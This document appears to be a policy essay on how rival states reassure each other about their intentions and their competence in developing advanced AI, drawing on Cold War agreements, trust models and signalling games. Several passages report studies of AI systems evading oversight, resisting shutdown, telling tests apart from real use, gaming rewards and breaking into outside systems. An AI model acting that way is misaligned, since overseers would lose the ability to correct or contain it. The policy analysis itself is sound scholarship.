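# Reassurance about intentions and reassurance about competence between states developing advanced AI

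## Why rival states reassure each other, and what advanced AI adds

Reassurance between states means giving another state grounds to expect less harm from one's own. During the Cold War, it mostly concerned armies. If a country moves 60,000 soldiers close to its border for an exercise, the neighbour worries that the exercise is cover for an invasion and wants to know what the commanders have decided. If a company in the same country builds an AI system that can work by itself across the internet, the neighbour may still worry about plans. It may also worry that the system will escape its operators' control and damage the neighbour's banks or power grid without anyone in the country intending it, and knowing what the government has decided would not settle that worry.

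The worry about intentions is the older one, and the standard account of it is the security dilemma. A state that feels exposed buys tanks. It may only want to be safe, but its neighbour can't see the motive, and tanks bought for defence can usually be used to invade. So the neighbour arms as well, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both end up poorer and no safer, possibly without either having wanted anything that belonged to the other. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, examined the problem and ways of easing it in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

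Reassurance is one way to ease the fear between rival states. A government with no hostile intentions toward its neighbour gains from making that clear, because the neighbour's fear costs the government money and might even provoke an attack. But a government with hostile intentions gains just as much from looking harmless, which is why steps that let the other side check something for itself are attractive.

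A confidence-building measure is an agreed step that reduces uncertainty between states without limiting their forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, likewise distinguish confidence-building, which works through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which works through agreed limits and reductions. Confidence-building measures fall into a few types. Communication measures, such as a hotline between capitals, let governments ask each other what is going on. Under notification measures, a state announces an activity before it starts. Observation measures let foreigners watch, either as invited guests or as inspectors with a right to come. Constraint measures come closest to arms control because they restrict when or how a state may carry out an activity, though not how many troops or weapons it may have.

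### The rules of Helsinki and Stockholm

Two European agreements show how these measures work. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) brought together 35 states, made up of the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. In the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act*, signed on 1 August 1975, they agreed to tell one another about large manoeuvres in advance, giving the purpose, area, dates, and number and type of forces. They were concerned about the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", especially where a state lacked clear and timely information. The commitment was voluntary. Host states could decide whether to invite observers and how many, and no state had a right of inspection.

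The states took eleven years to agree on something stronger. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the delegations spent eighteen months arguing over what the conference was for. The Soviet Union and its allies favoured a largely declaratory approach, while the NATO countries wanted concrete measures. A deal looked possible only in the late summer of 1986, when Moscow showed it was willing to accept inspectors on Soviet soil. Both sides got something in the final text, which opens with about twenty paragraphs renouncing force and affirming other principles, followed by about seventy paragraphs of rules.

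| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice due for | manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops | activities of at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks; landings and parachute drops of at least 3,000 troops |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | at the host's choice | mandatory invitation from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Annual calendar | none | due by 15 November for the following year |
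| Very large activities | no rule | above 40,000 troops, only if in the annual calendar; above 75,000, only if forecast two years ahead |
| Inspection | none | on request, with no right of refusal; at most three a year in any one state |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European frontiers | everything west of the Urals |

Suppose a general staff plans to attack in June under cover of an exercise of 60,000 troops. The later Stockholm rules require it to list the exercise in the calendar it sends to 34 other governments by the previous November, with the area, the number of troops and a two-week window for the start. The intended victim then has about seven months to consider this. Six weeks before the exercise, the staff must supply the dates of each phase, the number of tanks and heavy guns, and the expected number of air sorties. It must also invite up to two observers from every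 other state, brief them daily with maps and let them watch major combat units.

The staff could gather its troops in secret, but any state that suspects a build-up can demand an inspection. The host must reply within 24 hours of the request and let the team in within 36. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to look around, from the ground or the air, and the host cannot delay them by disputing their reasons.

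An army can still attack under these rules, but it loses surprise, because it must either announce its preparations or break the rules while still preparing, which would itself warn other states. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a similar gain: no state could mass forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection, and this reduced a remote but still significant risk of surprise attack. The rules had gaps, however. A state that called out its troops without warning them beforehand had to notify the others only when the activity began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Hosts could also keep inspectors out of restricted sites, and no state had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country.

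These measures address doubts about intentions. Under the Stockholm text, observers confirm that the activity is "non-threatening in character" and matches the notice. The notification form has lines for the purpose of the exercise, the level of command and the categories of aircraft, but none for accidents or safety procedures. An observer might learn something about competence by noticing that gun crews were careless with live shells, but the rules do not require observers to check for this.

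That omission was sensible in 1986, because a badly run exercise mostly endangers the soldiers in it, and a configuration error does not send an armoured division across a border.

### What advanced AI adds

The systems at issue are general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so that the same model may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The report is about the closest thing the field has to a shared international description. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

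Frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable of these models, are usually private companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable held in Washington in February 2026. Participants said that the American government led the research on nuclear weapons and oversaw the safeguards, but that it has only limited means of steering AI research directly. A government that announced a manoeuvre in 1987 was describing an army under its own orders, whereas one that offers reassurance about its country's AI work is describing what firms do, and it may not know all of it.

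Inspectors also have less to measure in AI systems than in missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful tendency in an AI system before it does damage. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

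Many newer AI systems are agents, which plan a series of steps toward a goal and carry them out with software tools, often online, without a person approving each step. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the work of Bengio and colleagues, reports that the more autonomy an agent has, the harder it is for people to step in before a failure causes harm. A failure can also cross borders, because computers in different countries run much the same software on connected networks. An agent that finds a way into one company's servers may have found a way into servers on another continent.

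Some failures of this kind are ordinary accidents, in which a system misreads its instructions or deletes the wrong files, and its operators notice and switch it off. Loss of control is worse, and experts define it in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) focuses on the operators, who can no longer reliably predict, constrain or override what a system pursues. The Singapore definition is narrow, perhaps too narrow for a neighbouring state, which can suffer badly in the days before the operators regain control. For relations between states, a more useful definition covers any case in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's authority and they cannot promptly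 stop it.

Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable output and separate from malicious use. According to Inside Privacy, they think it could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. They also report wide disagreement about how likely it is. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts consider it implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously, and control, once lost, might be very expensive or impossible to regain. The Singapore document similarly does not treat research on component abilities, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. In 2026, however, AI agents under test did break into the systems of outside companies.

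A neighbouring state has reason to worry while this dispute is unresolved, because even a modest probability of very large harm deserves attention. That probability depends partly on how well another country's engineers do their work.

Rival states start closer together on loss of control of AI than they did on tanks, since no state gains territory from it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states disagree about much of AI safety, such as bias and misinformation, but agree somewhat more that loss of control should be avoided. The limits of this agreement are less clear, because the Singapore document also covers people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and in those cases intention is part of the cause.

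Rival states also still fear each other's intentions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure lines between senior American and Chinese officials for AI and cybersecurity, so that neither side mistakes rapid technical progress for a sign of imminent aggression. This risk is a form of the security dilemma. Fears about a rival's intentions and fears about its competence may also reinforce each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* hypothesises that wars among smaller powers make loss of control more dangerous, because governments under pressure deploy systems they cannot fully control, in conditions where people are slow to notice a fault. The paper presents this as its most speculative claim, with little direct evidence. The reasoning would also apply, less strongly, to a tense peace between great powers.

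### The workshop of 2023

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California had already held a workshop on whether the Cold War tools would carry over to AI, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) presents the results. It groups the proposals under four headings drawn from a United Nations list: communication and coordination, observation and verification, cooperation and integration, and transparency. The headings do not include constraint, and Shoker and colleagues observe that states seldom limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

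The proposals closest to Cold War practice were hotlines, which would help governments establish who or what had caused a military escalation. The workshop participants recognised that hotlines have limits. In February 2023, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Participants also suggested a shared database of security incidents involving AI models. As one precedent for the need, Shoker and colleagues cite an accidental collision in 2017 that killed ten sailors on the USS *John S. McCain* after new touchscreen controls had confused the crew. But participants could not settle which events would count as incidents, or why a state or company would report its own.

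Other proposals concerned the models themselves. Developers could publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Outsiders have trouble verifying these cards, and Shoker and colleagues point out that an adversary may have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. Watermarks would mark content as AI-generated to keep a forged video from setting off a crisis, though a determined forger can remove them. States could tell each other how they test and approve AI systems without handing over the systems, or at least name the officials who give approval. The remaining proposals were joint attempts to find a model's faults, joint tabletop simulations of crises, and shared datasets and tests.

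Shoker and colleagues thought some of this feasible even between competitors, because safety research is partly separate from performance research, so a company can share its safety work without revealing how it improves performance. They were less sure about governments, because diplomats can hardly give assurances about capabilities they do not know exist in their own countries.

Participants at the 2023 workshop concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons and escalation through misperception. Shoker and colleagues left cyber risks out of the proceedings because they thought the subject deserved its own forum. That was reasonable at the time, but the proceedings don't cover the route by which an agent that had escaped its operators would most probably reach another country.

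Interest in confidence-building measures has since grown. The Federation of American Scientists lists gradual confidence-building among its policy options and warns against assuming that an AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system would be easy to build. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China. Governments therefore have a range of tools, most of them descended from agreements meant to expose hidden plans of attack. It is unclear which of them, if any, would help a rival judge a state's capacity to manage the risk that its own developers create.

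## What counts as intention and what counts as competence

Whether a measure helps a rival judge a state's capacity depends on what that capacity consists of and how it differs from good intentions. Management researchers have drawn a similar distinction in studying trust between people. Later models of trust have kept the structure that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). The paper defines trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, even if it cannot monitor or control the other.

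Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of what makes a person trustworthy and settled on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular field. Benevolence is how much someone wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

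Their example is an employee looking for a mentor. A manager who knows the business well may not care what happens to the employee. A manager known for honesty may not know enough to help. And a manager who is fond of the employee but doesn't know what to tell whom in the firm could seriously damage the employee's career while trying to advance it. The three qualities are related, but a person can have any of them without the others.

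Some field evidence supports this. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tracked employees' trust in their top managers for 14 months. Trust rose after employees got an appraisal system they found more acceptable, and their views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the increase. However, a study of employees and their bosses is weak evidence about governments.

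Ability also depends on the task. Mayer and colleagues think the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" A country with well-run nuclear reactors may have little idea how to control AI agents. Even skill in building AI is a poor guide to skill in controlling it. Shoker and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, such as explaining nuclear physics, from its safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Developers can greatly improve the capability while the safeguard hardly changes, so a state with the world's leading models may still be bad at controlling them.

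### When the trusted party is a government

Mayer and colleagues warn that their model covers one particular party's trust in another within an organisation and may not hold elsewhere. Benevolence, in the sense of wishing the other party well, is too high a standard for rival states. A government would be content if its rival had no wish to harm it.

Scholars of international relations have focused mostly on intentions. Rathbun (2011) writes in *Before Hegemony* that rationalist accounts base trust between states on information about each other's interests. He argues that a general belief in the trustworthiness of others comes before states build institutions. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* attributes failures to cooperate to policy-makers' wrong inferences about an opponent's motives and intentions. Even a government that judged those motives and intentions correctly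 might not know whether the opponent's engineers could stop a runaway system.

A state also has less choice about its exposure than an employee. The employee can decide not to tell a manager about her mistakes, but a state can avoid exposure to an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad only by cutting itself off from the networks its economy runs on. Its position is closer to that of a farmer waiting for rain, which Mayer and colleagues give as an example of risk without trust. So it makes more sense to ask how much harm the state expects than how much it trusts.

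The largest change is that there is no longer a single party to trust. The government sets foreign policy, but private companies have the engineers and the computers. An observer may learn a lot about the government's aims from its diplomats but nothing about the companies' skill, and it would learn equally little about the government's aims by visiting a company's laboratory. The companies also have aims of their own, such as getting a product out before a competitor does.

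Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager whose decisions look inconsistent until the staff learn that they came from the manager's superiors, and then nobody doubts the manager's integrity. With AI, the confusion may be reversed, with a foreign government holding a state responsible for something that one of its companies did without orders. The state may truthfully reply that it gave none. That reply clears the state of bad intentions, but it also amounts to an admission that the state did not control the company.

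### Definitions

Intention means a government's aims and what it would choose to do with advanced AI if the technology worked as it wished. It includes the limited goodwill that rivals can hope for, and most of integrity, because a government that breaks its word is making a choice. A state can give evidence of its intentions through costly signals, which are actions that would require a hostile state to give up more than a well-meaning one.

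Competence is the combined ability of a government and its developers to keep what happens in line with what they chose, whether or not they chose well. A state that carries out an attack exactly as planned is competent in this sense.

An observer can tell whether a fear about a rival concerns intention or competence by imagining that people who wished the observer well took over the rival's government, while its engineers, companies and laws stayed the same. A fear about intention would disappear, but a fear about competence would remain.

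Two other factors affect the danger but fit neither definition neatly. One is priority, meaning how much effort a government puts into safety when that means giving up something else, such as speed. A government chooses its priorities, so they resemble intentions. But it can neglect safety without ill will toward its neighbours, and that neglect leads to accidents.

The history of the atomic bomb illustrates how far priorities can differ. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recount in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared the first bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton put the limit at three in a million. The calculated risk was lower, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a ten per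 cent or greater risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

Economists can describe the same choice as a choice of speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that decide at every moment how fast to develop AI, anywhere from a pause to full speed. It measures how far the leading company's capability exceeds a safety threshold. Neither company wants a disaster, which would end the profits of both, but each earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does.

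Outsiders can find it hard to tell what a government's priority is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would pursue its makers' intended goals, while declaring that it wants global dominance in AI. But they also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. They doubt that China is racing at all.

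The other intermediate factor is authority, a government's power to make its developers follow its decisions. Authority is a capacity, so it is close to competence, but lawyers usually know more about it than engineers do. A country might have peaceful leaders who care about safety and some of the best engineers in the world, but no law that lets anyone order a company to stop training a dangerous model.

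The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is a current example. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Under the accord alone, an administration that wanted a reluctant company to do more would therefore have to persuade it. Persuasion may not be enough, because competitors tend to spend too little on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies a model of the AI race to the accord, calls this a familiar mechanism.

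### Relative and absolute competence

Competence can also mean two things. A state has relative competence if its developers match the best practice known anywhere, and absolute competence if what they do is good enough for the problem they face. The difference rarely matters for bridges, because engineers have long known how to build bridges that stay up, but it matters for advanced AI because even the best practice in the world may not be good enough.

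Rendall and colleagues explain why the problem is hard. Developers often train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems find unintended ways to collect them. Even when a system does what its trainers want, they largely don't know why, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. The system could therefore behave quite differently once it is in use.

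It is still unclear how serious this is. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that if people handed AI research over entirely to AI systems and let it run at full speed, loss of control would be highly likely even with the best safeguards available. This is a judgement that nobody has been able to measure. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

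A toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as presented in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), helps distinguish the terms. Each actor has a safety range, the level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached so far. The actor is safe only while its safety range is above its frontier. Safety research raises the range, and general AI research raises the frontier. A state could have the highest safety range in the world, and so full relative competence, but still be unsafe because it has pushed its frontier above that range.

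The model also includes restraint, which means holding back frontier AI development. A state that cannot solve the safety problem may still be able to choose not to build the system that creates it. Whether it does depends on its priority and authority.

### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four imaginary states. The last column gives the result of putting well-wishers in charge.

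| State | Hostile aims | Safety has priority | Can match best practice | Best practice is enough | Fear remains under friendly leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with weak technique | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Skilled, cutting corners to win a race | no | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Skilled and hostile | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Skilled and careful, facing an unsolved problem | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

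The careful state with weak technique lacks only competence. New leaders would inherit the same engineers and would regret an accident no more sincerely than the old leaders would. But someone else knows how to do the work properly, so the state could learn.

The observer stops fearing the skilled and hostile state when its leaders leave power. The state's competence never reassured the observer and may have been part of the threat.

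It is harder to say whether a state that cuts corners has shown bad intentions or poor competence. If it was racing against the observer, leaders who wished the observer well would have less reason to hurry. But they might also be racing against a third country, or sincerely think the risk is small. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a rival's decisive lead could push otherwise responsible actors into cutting corners. If that is right, much of the danger comes from the situation, and decent people who took office in it might cut corners too.

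Some of the damage would also outlast a change of policy. *Against racing to AGI* points out that safety researchers use existing AI systems in their work. If a country develops AI twice as fast, each generation of systems lasts half as long, so researchers have half as much time to learn from it and know less when they reach each level of capability. New leaders could slow development immediately, but researchers would still need time to catch up, so giving safety a low priority in one year leads to a lack of competence a few years later.

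When a state faces an unsolved problem, neither friendly leaders nor better engineers can fix it, so the state can only hold back. To do so at the right moment, it must know that the problem is unsolved, but even a careful government may sincerely believe that its safeguards are sufficient. Rendall and colleagues expect even those who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Knowing its own limits is therefore part of a state's competence, and maybe the part that an outsider would most like to check.

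### Is carelessness a choice?

A sceptic could argue that questions about competence are really questions about intention, because accidents happen when people take too little care, and governments decide how much care to take. On this view, a government that truly cared about its neighbours would spend whatever safety required, so a state with a dangerous AI programme shows that it cares little about them.

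A well-known model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), treats safety in just this way. Each competitor has a level of capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes it less likely to win. The winner's probability of avoiding disaster equals its chosen level of safety, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Each competitor is tempted to choose slightly less safety to get ahead, which gives the others a reason to do the same. If this model were complete, an observer would only need to know what level of safety the rival had chosen.

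The objection is largely right about priority. If a government knows how to make its systems safer and decides not to, that decision affects other countries, and they may reasonably hold it against the government.

But the model assumes that any developer willing to make the necessary sacrifices can be fully safe, since a winner that chooses a safety level of 1 is certain to avoid disaster. In Carlsmith's model, researchers have to extend the safety range, and they may fail. If nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, a government can put all its effort into controlling it and still get a bad result. And a careless developer may have no accident for years because its systems happen to be easy to manage or because it has been lucky. Knowing how hard a developer tries is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous its systems are.

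A state's lack of skill may also go back to a choice, such as not training more safety engineers ten years ago. That may matter for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't help another state predict what will happen next year. That prediction depends partly on how quickly the problem can be fixed. A driver who hits a parked car because he was looking at his phone can put the phone away today, while a learner who hits it because he has never driven on ice needs a winter of practice, however willing he is.

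The objection is strongest against a state that goes ahead knowing it cannot control what it builds. Such a state could stop, so others can infer something about its aims or priorities from its failure to do so. The objection is weaker against a government that is wrong about its own safeguards or has no power to stop its companies, because it would have chosen differently if it had known better or been able to.

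### A simple model of expected harm

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a state which builds a very powerful AI endangers its rivals' survival if it loses control of the system, and also endangers it if it keeps control. A short formula can put the two dangers together. Both the formula and its numbers are invented here for illustration and come from no published estimate:

H = h(1 − f)D + fL

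The observing state's expected harm is H = fL + (1 − f)hD, where f is the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, and h is the chance that the rival would use the AI to dominate the observer if it keeps control. L is the observer's loss if the rival loses control, and D is its loss if the rival dominates it. The formula multiplies hD by (1 − f) because a state can only use a system to dominate others while it controls that system. D and L can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

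Suppose that h is 0.2, f is 0.1, D is 50 and L is 100. There are three possible outcomes:

- The rival keeps control and dominates the observer. The chance is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and multiplied by a loss of 50 it adds 9 to the expected harm.
- The rival loses control. The chance is 0.1, and multiplied by a loss of 100 it adds 10.
- The rival keeps control and leaves the observer alone. The chance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and it adds nothing.

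H is therefore 19. In this example, the observer has slightly more to fear from the rival's mistakes than from its plans because L is twice as large as D, even though the observer thinks a deliberate bid for dominance is more likely than a loss of control. A government that thought domination was the worse outcome would reverse the two values.

Very different rivals can have the same total H. A state with no wish to dominate anyone and a 0.19 chance of losing control has an H of 19, and so does a state with perfect control and a 0.38 chance of choosing to dominate. The observer has equal reason to worry about both, but a perfect pledge of peaceful use would eliminate the danger only from the second state.

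Priority and authority have no symbols of their own because they work mainly through f, as do relative and absolute competence. Suppose the best known methods, fully applied, would lower f from 0.1 to 0.06. The difference of 0.04 then comes from weak technique, low priority or weak authority, all of which the rival could fix using existing knowledge. Doing so would lower H from 19 to 15.4. The remaining 0.06 comes from the unsolved part of the problem, and only new research or leaving the system unbuilt can remove it.

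The formula treats loss of control as one event with a fixed amount of harm, but actual losses could range from a few days of disruption to a catastrophe, so L has to stand for an average. It also lets h and f vary separately, which they may not do in practice. A government determined to dominate others may rush, and in that case f is high partly because h is. Friendlier leaders would then lower both, at least to the extent that the government, not its companies, had caused the haste. A lower f does not always lower H, because better control also makes the AI more useful to a rival that means to dominate.

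## How a state shows that its intentions are peaceful

An observer has to estimate h, the chance that a rival would use its AI to dominate, from what the rival says and does, but a hostile rival also wants to look harmless. Political scientists address this problem with signalling models, which compare how willing peaceful and hostile states are to take the same step. Kydd set out the best-known model of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it further in a 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

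### How a signal changes a belief

In this model, trust is the observer's estimate of the probability that the other state is peaceful. This is a narrower meaning than Mayer and colleagues gave the term.

To take an example with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, so its prior trust in the rival is 50 per cent. The rival then takes a step that requires some sacrifice, such as pulling its forces back from a shared border. The observer believes that peaceful states take this step 90 per cent of the time and hostile states 30 per cent of the time. Among 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 peaceful states and 15 of the 50 hostile ones would take the step. Since 45 of those 60 states are peaceful, the observer's trust in a state that takes the step should rise to 75 per cent.

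The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

t′ = tp / (tp + (1 − t)q)

Here t is the prior trust, t′ is the updated trust, p is the chance that a peaceful state takes the step, and q is the chance that a hostile state does.

If making a pledge requires no sacrifice, a hostile state may be as likely to make it as a peaceful one. An observer then learns nothing from the pledge, even if the state making it is sincere. For example, if the observer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the state is peaceful, and both kinds of state would make the pledge 95 per cent of the time, the estimate stays at 50 per cent after the pledge is made.

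Trust in a state that declines the costly step falls to 12.5 per cent, because only 5 peaceful states decline it, compared with 35 hostile ones. An observer who starts with 10 per cent trust should raise it only to 25 per cent after seeing a state take the step, and would need to see a second, independent step of the same strength to reach 50 per cent.

If every hostile state would use its AI to dominate and no peaceful state would, h is 1 minus trust. With the other values from the earlier example, a rise in trust from 50 to 75 per cent lowers the observer's expected harm from 32.5 to 21.25. Loss of control accounts for 10 units of the harm in both cases.

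### Why a hostile state might not imitate a peaceful one

The 90 and 30 per cent need an explanation, since a hostile state could simply copy the peaceful one. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the game that Kydd used to explain the difference. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete. Each knows its own type but not the other's. These are one state's payoffs:

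| | Rival cooperates | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful state cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Peaceful state competes | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile state cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Hostile state competes | 2 | 0 |

Peaceful and hostile states suffer equally when a rival exploits them. But a peaceful state most prefers mutual cooperation, while a hostile state most prefers to exploit a rival that cooperates.

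The states play twice and see each other's first move before making the second. Suppose prior trust is one third and the stakes are the same in both rounds. A hostile state that pretends to be peaceful in the first round gives up 1 unit whatever its rival does, because it gets 1 instead of 2 if the rival cooperates and −1 instead of 0 if the rival competes. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of facing a peaceful rival that it can exploit for 2 units in the second round, an average gain of two thirds of a unit. This is less than the 1 unit it gave up, so a hostile state does better if it doesn't pretend.

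A peaceful state that cooperates in the first round gains 1 unit if its rival cooperates and loses 1 if its rival competes. With a one-in-three chance that the rival is peaceful and cooperates, the state loses an average of one third of a unit in that round. But if the rival is peaceful, the state also earns 2 units from cooperation in the second round. That adds an average of two thirds of a unit, which is more than the first-round loss, so cooperating first is worth the risk.

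The result depends on the size of the first-round stakes. If they are half as large as those in the second round, a hostile state loses only half a unit by pretending, so it has a reason to imitate the peaceful state. If they are three times as large, a peaceful state expects to lose a whole unit by cooperating first, so it won't. A useful gesture has to put enough at stake to deter a hostile state, but not so much that a frightened peaceful state won't make it.

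Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. Leaders sink costs when they pay in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment their own public would punish them for breaking. Both can show resolve as well as goodwill. A government that wants to reassure might sink costs by scrapping missiles it has already bought, or tie its hands by passing a law against building more.

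A government ties its hands when it makes a promise that it would be punished for breaking. This has an advantage for honest governments, which keep the promise and so avoid the punishment. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) points out that a credible signal must harm a dishonest sender but need not harm an honest one. It adds that the best-known ways of reassuring a rival usually do harm honest states, by leaving them more exposed to attack. A promise ties a leader's hands only if somebody would notice a breach and could punish it.

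### What the method assumes

A signal can tell an observer about a state's intentions if four assumptions hold:

1. The sender knows its own type, so its behaviour can reveal it.
2. The sender's choices determine the outcome. A state that decides to cooperate does in fact cooperate.
3. The signal costs a hostile state more than a peaceful one.
4. The other side can observe whether the sender has done what it signalled.

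All four assumptions are harder to meet when the fear concerns competence, but they fit a fear of invasion quite well. A government usually knows whether it is planning a war, its army normally obeys it, and giving up surprise hurts an attacker more than a defender. At Stockholm, the states met the fourth assumption by giving one another the right to inspect.

Recent American and Chinese pledges about military AI meet the assumptions less well.

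### Lima, November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

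In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who had handled arms control at the National Security Council, traced the statement to a sentence in the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022. In it, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year. American diplomats then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China and got a simpler one. Vaddi considers it a win that the same sentence appeared in two readouts, but he wouldn't call it an agreement.

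The first two assumptions largely hold here, because each leader can know whether he wants to leave a nuclear launch to a machine and has formal authority over the forces that would carry it out.

The third assumption is the weak one, because a hostile government gives up almost nothing by making the pledge. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, recalled in the same conversation that when he suggested renouncing the use of AI for nuclear decisions, Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would want to use it that way. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls the Lima statement "low-hanging fruit". He thinks the decision to use nuclear weapons is the one leaders would be least willing to hand to a computer. This should apply equally to leaders who plan to start a nuclear war and leaders who dread one, since both want to decide for themselves.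 If an observer thinks that 95 per cent of peaceful governments and 90 per cent of hostile ones would make this pledge, the pledge should raise its confidence that a government is peaceful from 50 per cent to about 51.

Ford mentions one exception, the Soviet system Perimeter. The Soviet Union apparently built it to launch its remaining missiles automatically if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. Ford believes Russia still has it in service. Russia would therefore give up more by making the same pledge, because it might have to dismantle Perimeter. But such a system also appeals to a government that only fears being struck first, so dismantling it would be weak evidence that Russia was peaceful.

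The Lima statement gives some evidence of intentions. McGuire notes that China is rarely willing to say anything about its nuclear policy, so its agreement suggests that it took the subject seriously. But the agreement suggests a wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a machine, which is different from a wish to avoid aggression. The American sentence of 2022 appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation and responded to fear of accidents as much as to fear of an enemy's plans.

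A breach would also be hard to detect. Vaddi points out that to check the commitment, each side would need to understand how the other is putting AI into its armed forces, which both keep secret. A rival might learn of a breach from a spy, a defector or a change in published doctrine, but otherwise the first sign could be the launch.

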